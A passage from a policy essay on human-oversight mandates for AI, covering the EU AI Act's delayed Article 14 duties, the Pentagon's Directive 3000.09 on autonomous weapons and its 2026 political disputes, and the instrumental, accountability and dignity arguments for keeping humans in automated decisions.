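The amendment changed where Article 14 applies. Delegated acts due by August 2, 2027 can limit the Act's duties, including human oversight, for products with equally protective safety laws. These acts may not lower the overall level of protection, and either Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within three months.

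Machinery no longer falls under the ordinary high-risk regime. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect the Act's design rules, including Article 14. Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over, so a factory that uses AI as a safety component in a robot will have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer, although workplace safety law may impose a similar duty.

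### Late standards or a weaker safeguard

According to the regulation's recitals, the EU delayed the requirements because starting without standards and national supervisory authorities risked raising compliance costs and leading member states to apply the rules differently. The standards were not ready. Germany's standards institute opened the draft on human oversight for comment five days after makers were originally supposed to comply. A small company selling CV software would have had to guess what a regulator would accept as effective oversight, and some countries had no regulator to ask. If the EU had kept the August 2026 date, companies might have written manuals hastily and provided little real oversight.

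Critics can reply that the Act never made compliance conditional on standards. A maker does not need a standard to understand that recruiters should be able to reverse a rejection. The Commission could also have filled the gap with its own specifications or guidance, and their absence is listed in the recitals as one reason for the delay. In effect, applicants wait longer for a safeguard because the institutions responsible for preparing it were late. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement and cite this one as a precedent.

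The delay will have a lasting effect because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The amendment moved the cut-off for this exemption from August 2, 2026 to the new start dates and clarified that it covers a whole type and model. A maker that sells one copy of its CV software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without building in the oversight that Article 14 requires, and employers who use it are exempt from Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, but private employers and banks face no such deadline.

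Software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Still, the rule gives makers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later updates as minor. Nobody has yet tested how much retraining counts as a significant change in a model's design.

The amendment also softened a rule that had applied since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems, but until it applies, only the weaker of the two duties is in force.

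Late standards are a good reason to move the start date, but not to exempt products that reach the market in the meantime from the oversight rules for as long as their design stays the same. A short grace period for existing products, like the one public authorities have, would have given makers time to adapt without leaving some job and loan applicants without Article 14's protection indefinitely.

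## Human judgment over the use of force: Directive 3000.09

The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to weapons. The nearest equivalent for the US armed forces is Directive 3000.09. Like Article 14, it mostly governs how engineers design a system and what the people in charge of it must be able to do, but no outside regulator enforces it.

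### How the directive classifies weapons

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target, however sophisticated the software is. Suppose an Army captain with an armed drone hears that six enemy tanks are crossing a bridge. If she picks out one tank on her screen and the drone steers itself into it, the drone is semi-autonomous. It is still semi-autonomous if she picks all six and leaves the order of attack to the software, because a particular formation counts as a "specific target group." But if she sends the drone to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten square kilometers over the next 40 minutes, the drone is autonomous, because under the Department of Defense's glossary a model of tank is a general type and not a specific group.

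In the third case, the captain still chooses the kind of target, the area and the time. The software selects only which tanks to hit.

The semi-autonomous category is wide. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and time the shot, as long as the operator selects each target or group of targets. The definition sets no minimum for how carefully the operator must decide. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if a captain approves each suggested target within three seconds, though a bank clerk who approved loan refusals that quickly would probably fail the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement.

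The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters more as armies use AI to recommend targets. A program that only lists suggested targets may not count as a weapon, even if officers strike everything on the list. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

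### What "appropriate" means

The central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," takes up one sentence, and the glossary does not define "appropriate." The US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

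Judgment in this sense is also broader than manual control, because it concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The captain who chose the type of tank, the area and the time may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even though she never saw the tanks that the drone destroyed.

The flexibility makes sense because a single fixed rule would be too strict for some weapons or too loose for others. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and if an officer had to approve every shot, some missiles would get through. A drone that hunts vehicles near a town gives its operators more time and has more ways to hit the wrong thing, so the appropriate level of human judgment there is presumably higher.

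The Arms Control Association notes that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a weapon falls short of the standard. Officials who want less human involvement in some type of weapon can, without amending the directive, conclude that a lower level has become appropriate.

The requirements around that sentence are more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get new input from an operator. So the captain's drone must stop looking if it has found no tank after 40 minutes, unless an operator gives it new input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment,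 and anyone who authorizes or operates a weapon must follow the law of war.

### The mistaken belief in a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Many people, including some in the military, believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones, said that department policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorize an attack. Pelini was "simply wrong," according to the paper.

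The department itself has repeated the mistake. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a defense official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. But the directive sets out a process for approving weapons that select their own targets. The official may have been describing current practice, which could well be stricter than the rule.

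An officer who mistakenly thinks the directive forbids autonomous weapons will not propose one, so the misreading works like a stricter rule. A memo correcting it could lead to more autonomous weapons without any change to the directive. Legislators who make the same mistake may see no reason to pass a law requiring what they think is already compulsory.

### Testing

The directive relies heavily on testing beforehand because an operator may be unable to correct a weapon that is already acting by itself. Testers must check the hardware and software and try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and might use decoys, jam signals or feed the sensors false data. If the weapon uses AI, the tests must also confirm that the armed forces can quickly reprogram it with new data. Changes made after a weapon enters service require new tests to confirm that they have not weakened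 critical safety features.

These rules allow some failures. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive does not require evidence that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would in the same situation. Reviewers could therefore approve a weapon that performs worse than a person or reject one that performs better, depending on what they find acceptable.

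### The two senior reviews

Three senior officials must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it again.

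At the first review, officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and minimizes failures. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they must verify that tests have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have completed their review. They must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures.

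For most programs, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology. A laboratory can therefore build and test an autonomous prototype without senior approval. But it needs that approval to send the prototype into combat, even as an experiment, because the second review covers any operational use.

An approved weapon needs another review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The armed services can ask a working group of department officials whether a weapon needs review, but the directive does not require them to. Much therefore depends on how a program office judges its own software updates. The AI Act has a similar problem, because a maker has an interest in calling a design change minor.

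### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that the armed forces do not intend to use in any autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
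- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The last three exemptions cover weapons that target equipment. A gun that automatically shoots down drones over a base needs no senior review as long as an operator supervises it. A commander who wanted the gun to select approaching soldiers as targets by itself would need specific approval, because the exemption would no longer apply. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules and the "appropriate levels" standard. Department guidance must require a program to document why it is exempt, but the directive does not require the senior officials to check the claim.

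A single sentence in the directive allows any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews to ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them for "urgent military need." The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review after the emergency. A waiver covers the legal checks that form part of the senior reviews, although the armed services must still carry out legal reviews of weapons under other directives. The testing rules, the "appropriate levels" standard and the law of war continue to apply.

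Wars produce urgent needs, so the armed forces are most likely to seek a waiver when they are about to use a weapon. That is also when a mistake in an unreviewed weapon would do the most harm. But a review that nobody could suspend might leave troops without a defense against a new threat, and a department in that position might ignore the rule.

### From the 2012 version to the 2023 version

Department policy requires officials to update or cancel a directive by its tenth anniversary, Kahn explains, so they had to revisit the 2012 directive. A 2017 update had left its language largely unchanged. Before the rewrite, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for it, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full senior review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. So the first decade probably had no reviews, rather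 than secret ones, either because no weapon had needed one or because officials had avoided designs that would.

The rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart that shows when a weapon needs review, and the working group. But it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which considers the policy inadequate, also found that the new version did not radically change the old one. The Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), stresses that the department kept the duty to use such weapons with care and under the law of war.

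The 2023 version did loosen one rule. In 2012, the exemption from senior review covered only weapons defending bases and vehicles with people in them, and the 2023 version extended it to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. As the armed forces buy more drones, more of the weapons that protect them can be exempt.

The new definition of an autonomous weapon also replaces "human operator" with "operator." This change caused more alarm than it deserved, since the glossary defines an operator as a person and the meaning is the same.

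The flowchart showed program managers when to seek a review, but the public did not learn whether they did. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process or would do so.

### The duties that Congress added

Congress has never written the directive into law, but it has used three National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs) to add requirements to disclose information about it. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defense policy, so members have a regular chance to attach such provisions.

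Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 requires changes to the directive to be reported. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers. Section 1061 also makes legal reviews part of the yearly report, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

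Together these provisions make it hard to hide a change from Congress. Suppose the deputy secretary waives the reviews for an autonomous drone, and the department later deletes the reviews from the directive. The department must tell Congress about both decisions, and the committees can hold hearings, withhold money or write a stricter rule into the next act. But none of the provisions requires Congress to approve the decisions first. The duty to report changes also applies only when the directive's text changes. If officials start accepting a lower level of judgment as "appropriate" without changing the text, section 251 does not require them to tell anyone. The yearly report might reveal the shift, but only if it describes how people actually supervise the weapons.

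### A dispute over "any lawful use"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo calling for an "AI-first" fighting force and for contracts that would let the department put suppliers' AI to "any lawful use." Neither the directive nor any US statute bans autonomous weapons, so lawful uses could include them. A supplier that accepted the clause would have to rely on the department's internal rules to limit how it used the supplier's AI.

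Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did not accept it and refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

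The argument was partly about who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted a contract stricter than the directive. The case for the department is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a company should not be able to withhold a tool in the middle of a war. The case for Anthropic is that a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and that the department can rewrite its own policy at any time. Disagreement over terms made the dispute worse. Just Security argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends modestly updating the directive's definitions.

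War with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS. Early in the war, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, as Newsweek recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by late November, and Palantir, which makes the military's Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

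### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets a 90-day deadline for a new version of the directive and requires yearly reviews. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle tied to the progress of AI. Lawmakers could add yearly reviews to other laws, though a review can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it.

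The memorandum gives mixed signals about what the new version should contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy." But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which it defines as being open to monitoring and correction, and it holds commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI. It criticizes foreign rivals for neglecting "appropriate human oversight." It does not instruct Hegseth to keep, change or drop the "appropriate levels" standard or the senior reviews.

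Other parts of the memorandum turned the position against Anthropic into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the White House of paying only lip service to civil liberties.

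Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected mainly to the haste. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that an enemy would have a motive to trick a hastily fielded American weapon into causing a serious accident in an allied country, because that country might then restrict US bases or overflights. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week.

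Others were less worried. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 version was already meant to adapt to new technology and that the armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. That argument is stronger for failures that endanger American troops than for those that endanger foreign civilians, because a commander may face fewer consequences for civilian deaths. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said any policy on AI could be outdated within six months. If so, a yearly review makes sense and a detailed statute could become obsolete.

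### The Senate's text and the House's

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which would write the directive's standard and reviews into statute. Most of that language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

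The draft is more specific than the directive in several places. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic it used to select targets. The department would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the draft does not.

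The supervision requirement could be stricter than it looks, because nobody can supervise or stop a drone that is out of contact, and autonomous weapons are built partly to keep working when an enemy has cut their radio link. If the law required continuous supervision, it would come close to requiring a human on the loop and would rule out some weapons that the directive allows. It would change much less if it required only that supervision be possible while the link works.

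The draft is also weak on testing. It relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to show that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also leaves "appropriate" as vague as before, so although Congress would make the standard harder to delete, the department would still decide in practice what it means.

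The House took a looser approach. Its Armed Services Committee approved a bill on June 4, the day before Trump signed the memorandum (Roll Call, 2026, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*). ARI, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, noted that the House's May draft would update policies on autonomous weapons and speed up the use of AI models, but would not strengthen requirements for human oversight. The full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

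### Where things stood in December 2026

The updated directive was due on September 3. Three months later, there was no public sign of a new version. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. If it did finish, section 251 would still require Hegseth to notify the defense committees, so members of Congress could know the contents before the public did. The 2023 version applies until a replacement takes effect.

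The department has set firmer dates for using such weapons. Vincent obtained a November 30 memo on the new Autonomous Warfare Command. It calls for nominating a commander by January 7, 2027, and starting operations by October 1. The milestones Vincent lists do not include the directive. Creating the command requires authority from Congress, but the memo's signatories wrote that without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

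International law is unlikely to settle the matter soon. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

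The fiscal 2027 defense act does not appear to have become law by early December. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee still cited it by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed only House texts and no final version agreed with the Senate. The watchdog group POGO described the act as "almost done." Both chambers must pass identical wording before the bill can go to the president, so the provisions on human judgment could still be kept, narrowed or dropped. Without them, Hegseth could replace the directive and would have to give Congress only notice and an explanation.

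## Who defends the mandates and for what reasons

Senator Gallego defends the Pentagon's directive because a hastily fielded weapon might kill American troops. Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, wants a human to bear responsibility whenever the armed forces use force. Some campaigners object to a machine killing anyone, even an enemy soldier who is a lawful target under the law of war. They can all support the same rule today. But if tests showed that an autonomous drone hit the wrong target half as often as a human crew, Gallego would have less reason to worry, while Kelly could still ask who is responsible for the remaining mistakes and the campaigners could still object for the same reason as before.

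The instrumental argument for a mandate is that a human makes the outcome better. The accountability argument is that a human can be held responsible for it. The dignity argument is that a machine wrongs people by judging or killing them, whatever the outcome. Lawmakers often don't say which of these arguments they have in mind. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count nine roles a human might play, including slowing a system down, giving reasons for its decisions and preserving a human job. They point out that nobody can tell whether a rule works without knowing which role the human is meant to play.

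### A human makes the outcome better

One argument for the mandates is that a person with the right information would notice some of the mistakes software makes. On this argument, the law should require human review if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce and the gain justifies the delay and the wages. A reviewer may spot a factual error, counteract a bias, or see that a generally sound recommendation does not suit the case. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will give the estimate less weight.

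Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, as a cautionary tale. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, accused them of fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. It could do all this without human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those that a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. The figures support review, although the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. They also suggest that the agency needed a better system even more than it needed reviewers.

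Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, extends that thought into a general objection to human review. In studies that Huq cites, probation officers who overruled a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. Limiting review to people who appeal may not help, because wealth, knowledge or social class can determine who appeals, and a reviewer cannot easily tell a true new fact from an invented one. Suppose software refuses 1,000 welfare claims, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 people appeal, including 20 of the 50 wrongly refused. If the reviewer corrects 15 of those 20 refusals but also grants 18 claims that the software had rightly refused, errors rise from 50 to 53. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" and put the effort into testing and improving the software.

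A defender of review can answer that these errors are not equally bad. In the example, 15 families get money they need and were due, while the state overpays 18 others, and many people would accept that result. But Huq warns that an undeserving claimant may take money from a needy one, and that in bail cases a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue instead that automated systems rely too much on what they can count, so handing them a decision about a person changes the nature of the decision. They too accept, however, that humans often review algorithms badly.

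The view that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, also faces a difficulty, because somebody must first settle what "better" means and build it into the machine. Cox (2026) points out in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that engineers and officials may be unsure about this even when they know all the facts. For instance, they may not know whether a runaway car should stay on course and hit five people or turn and hit one. Cox argues that picking an answer in advance doesn't account for the stakes.

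Someone who defends a mandate only on instrumental grounds should agree to relax it once a fair comparison shows that the system does at least as well alone. Both sides would have to agree before the comparison on which errors count and how heavily. In the welfare example, the software does better on a simple count of errors, but the reviewer may do better if errors are weighted by hardship. For weapons, the required standard may be higher than human performance. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought it unreasonable to demand that a weapon never err, since soldiers err too. But in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he wanted such weapons to withstand closer scrutiny than the average soldier.

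### A human can answer for it

Even a weapon that outperforms soldiers will sometimes kill the wrong people. Heyns argues that someone must be held accountable for these deaths, because a lack of accountability itself violates the right to life. A machine cannot be held accountable, since jailing or fining it would be futile. A person can fairly be blamed only for something they controlled, so for anyone to be accountable for a killing, they must have had control over it.

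When a loan is refused, being answerable may mean explaining the decision more than being punished for it. Cox doubts that humans explain themselves as well as their defenders suppose, even when they know their reasons and have good ones. A judge might think the landlord's reading of the law slightly more likely to be right, but rule for the tenant because wrongly ruling for the landlord would take away the tenant's home. The written judgment will probably say that the tenant's reading is correct and leave out the doubt that decided the case. If people accept such explanations from judges, they can hardly reject a machine just because its explanation doesn't match how it reached the result.

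A more practical objection is that a mandate can leave a person to take the blame for an AI system without giving them control over it. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the technology is protected at the operator's expense.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS John McCain, a destroyer that collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten of its sailors. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. Two helmsmen then missed a notice in very small type that showed which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody who developed or fielded the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing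 a modified version on its destroyers.

Defenders can answer that the captain lacked what a good mandate requires, which is the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A person who has all four can fairly be held responsible for that decision. But this defense works only for mandates that provide all four. A bank clerk with 72 seconds per file would, like the captain, take the blame for a decision without having had enough time to make it properly.

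New liability law would do more than any test result to satisfy people who defend the mandates on grounds of accountability. A legislature could make the supplier of a system, or the bank that uses it, pay for every wrongful decision without proof of fault. For autonomous weapons, Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for certain harms under a new law of "war torts." If whoever was best placed to prevent the error reliably compensated victims, much of the case for a human overseer would disappear. But compensation does not condemn anyone, so it would not satisfy people who want to see a culprit in court. Heyns feared that armies would come to treat a wrongful killing as a reason for technical improvements, which would fundamentally change how people understand the right to life.

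### Being judged or killed by a machine is a wrong in itself

Heyns argues that autonomous weapons should not be used to kill people, even if they came to surpass humans at targeting and could save many lives. In his view, every person is entitled to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual, and killing someone can be compatible with that only if a human being has considered whether it is really necessary. A machine cannot consider this, because it does not understand what a life is worth. Killing with an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs even a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

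Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge can consider whether a particular defendant should. Using machines also removes the chance of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. A weapon set to use all the force the law allows would have shot it down.

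Heyns's argument permits some autonomy, because it requires only that someone deliberate at some point in the process that leads to an attack, not that a human decide on every shot. The captain who sent her drone after one model of tank might meet this requirement, depending on how much she knew about who was there.

In civilian life the dignity argument takes a milder form. In 1990, for example, the European Commission worried about people being judged by their "data shadow" alone. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the argument, in which the human's presence itself shows respect, from a weaker one, in which the human matters because they can hear a person out and consider their circumstances.

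Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, collects objections to the dignity argument. Dieter Birnbacher denies that a machine's decision to kill is humiliating in itself. He accepts that the dread such weapons cause could violate civilians' dignity, but remotely controlled drones can also cause dread. Another critic, Saxton, notes that war in general compromises dignity. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that when a drone has an optional autonomous mode, only the operator knows whether a target's dignity was violated. The article concedes that a violation can occur without anyone detecting it, as when a peeping Tom is never caught.

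The objection that requiring human control could lead to more deaths is harder to answer. Suppose autonomous weapons would kill 60 civilians in a campaign in which soldiers would kill 100. Insisting on soldiers for the sake of dignity would then result in 40 more civilian deaths. Heyns replies that limits on force are not only a matter of numbers, and that the world becomes bleaker for everyone once machines may lawfully kill. This reply is weakest for those 40 people, because they also had dignity to protect.

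The dignity argument does not depend on machines being inaccurate, so evidence of their accuracy cannot refute it. This makes it attractive to campaigners. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges them to emphasize it over the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, because it is less susceptible to "technological fixes." Sharkey advises against relying on the dignity argument alone, because "dignity" is ambiguous and other weapons also violate it.

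People who accept the argument could still come to agree to relax the mandates in other ways. They might decide that saving lives outweighs the wrong. They might become convinced that a machine understands what it is doing, though Sharkey doubts this will ever be possible. Those who hold only the weaker version of the argument might be satisfied with an automated process that gave people a real hearing.

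### The defenders

In practical guidance, data protection authorities mostly explain Article 22 as a means to better decisions. The Dutch authority wants reviewers who know things that the software does not. Digital-rights groups put more weight on the imbalance of power between institutions and individuals. *Beyond Simplification*, by EDRi, a network of European campaign groups, opposes the Commission's proposal to let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in hiring, credit and access to services, with human review a formality. It also objects that the wider package would reinforce the imbalance of power, an objection that more accurate credit scores would not resolve.

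Human Rights Watch makes all three arguments. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), it warns that autonomous weapons would struggle to recognize civilians, that built-in biases could disproportionately harm some groups, and that operators or developers would be difficult to hold accountable. In older reports, it also argued that a machine cannot respect the value of a life. Better sensors would therefore address only some of its objections. It wants a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people.

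Legislators tend to defend the mandates by pointing to consequences and responsibility. Senator Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added a provision to the Senate's defense bill that he intends to require "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to a fear of legal and ethical exposure if weapons kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain."

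Unions and professional bodies usually say that their members make better decisions. Huq reports that an American nurses' union has urged patients to demand human medical judgment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified health professional, not an algorithm alone, to make an insurer's decisions to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Doctors know things about their patients that an insurer's software may miss, and they also get paid when insurers approve treatment.

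Such interests are common among the defenders. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence," which presents AI as a doctor's assistant. Fighter pilots resist the idea that drones can replace them, and lawyers insist that lawyers are needed. Campaign groups depend on donations, and regulators owe part of their role to the rules they enforce. These interests don't prove the defenders wrong, but outsiders should check their claims about performance, and some defenders may be slow to accept evidence against their own usefulness. Crootof and colleagues warn that protecting doctors' jobs would not be worthwhile if those doctors injured more patients.

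AI companies have taken different sides. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had rejected, according to Human Rights Watch. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons would fit either an instrumental argument or a dignity argument. The two arguments would lead to different conclusions only if the company judged a later model reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic's interests were also mixed, because the position put a $200 million contract at risk but was fairly popular. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Hegseth.

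### Those who want looser rules

Some opponents of the mandates care about the same outcomes as the instrumental defenders but read the evidence differently. Huq is one. Another is the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who argues in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a similar case for some autonomous weapons, because machines do not act out of fear, fatigue or revenge. Heyns concedes that a frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired at. Defenders and opponents who argue from performance should accept the same test. If a trial showed that human reviewers prevented more harm than they caused, the argument from performance would favor keeping them.

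The White House objects mainly to delay. The June 2026 memorandum treats slow procedures as a danger in themselves, so evidence that a review prevents some errors might not be enough to keep that review in place. Other opponents accept human oversight in principle but disagree about how widely to require it. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on automated decisions at work, citing "overly broad restrictions" on employers, according to the newsletter *You've Been Scored*. A narrower bill, SB 947, called for human oversight when AI assists in dismissals and gave workers a right to appeal.

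Opponents of the mandates have interests too. A bank that drops its loan reviewers saves their salaries, and a company that makes autonomous weapons can sell more of them under a looser rule. The Commission presented its data protection package as help for small and medium-sized businesses, but EDRi expects companies with extensive data infrastructure to benefit most.

### What the public says

Most Americans want a human to decide about lethal force, though the size of the majority depends on the wording. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 US adults on March 6–8, 2026, for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stricter rules. Seventy-five percent agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. But when asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on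 their own" to take a life in war, only 57 percent said no, and 29 percent said yes. Even many supporters of autonomous weapons can easily agree with the first statement, because they want a human to set the targets and limits.

A February poll used stronger wording and found a larger majority. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent of respondents, including 81 percent each of Democrats and Republicans, said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Directive 3000.09 does not require that, so most respondents wanted a stricter rule than the one in force. The poll also found that 75 percent thought AI was "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, so at least 54 percent must have agreed with both statements. Some of them might relax their view if AI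 became more reliable, although they could have other reasons for wanting a human to decide.

Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to testing this. It asked Americans whether they would rely on AI, a human or both to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. 3 percent chose AI alone, 14 percent chose a human alone and 81 percent chose both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a sign of distrust in AI. Respondents may also have reasonably guessed that two readers would catch more than one would. Asking the question again after telling respondents that the human would add errors would separate the two explanations.

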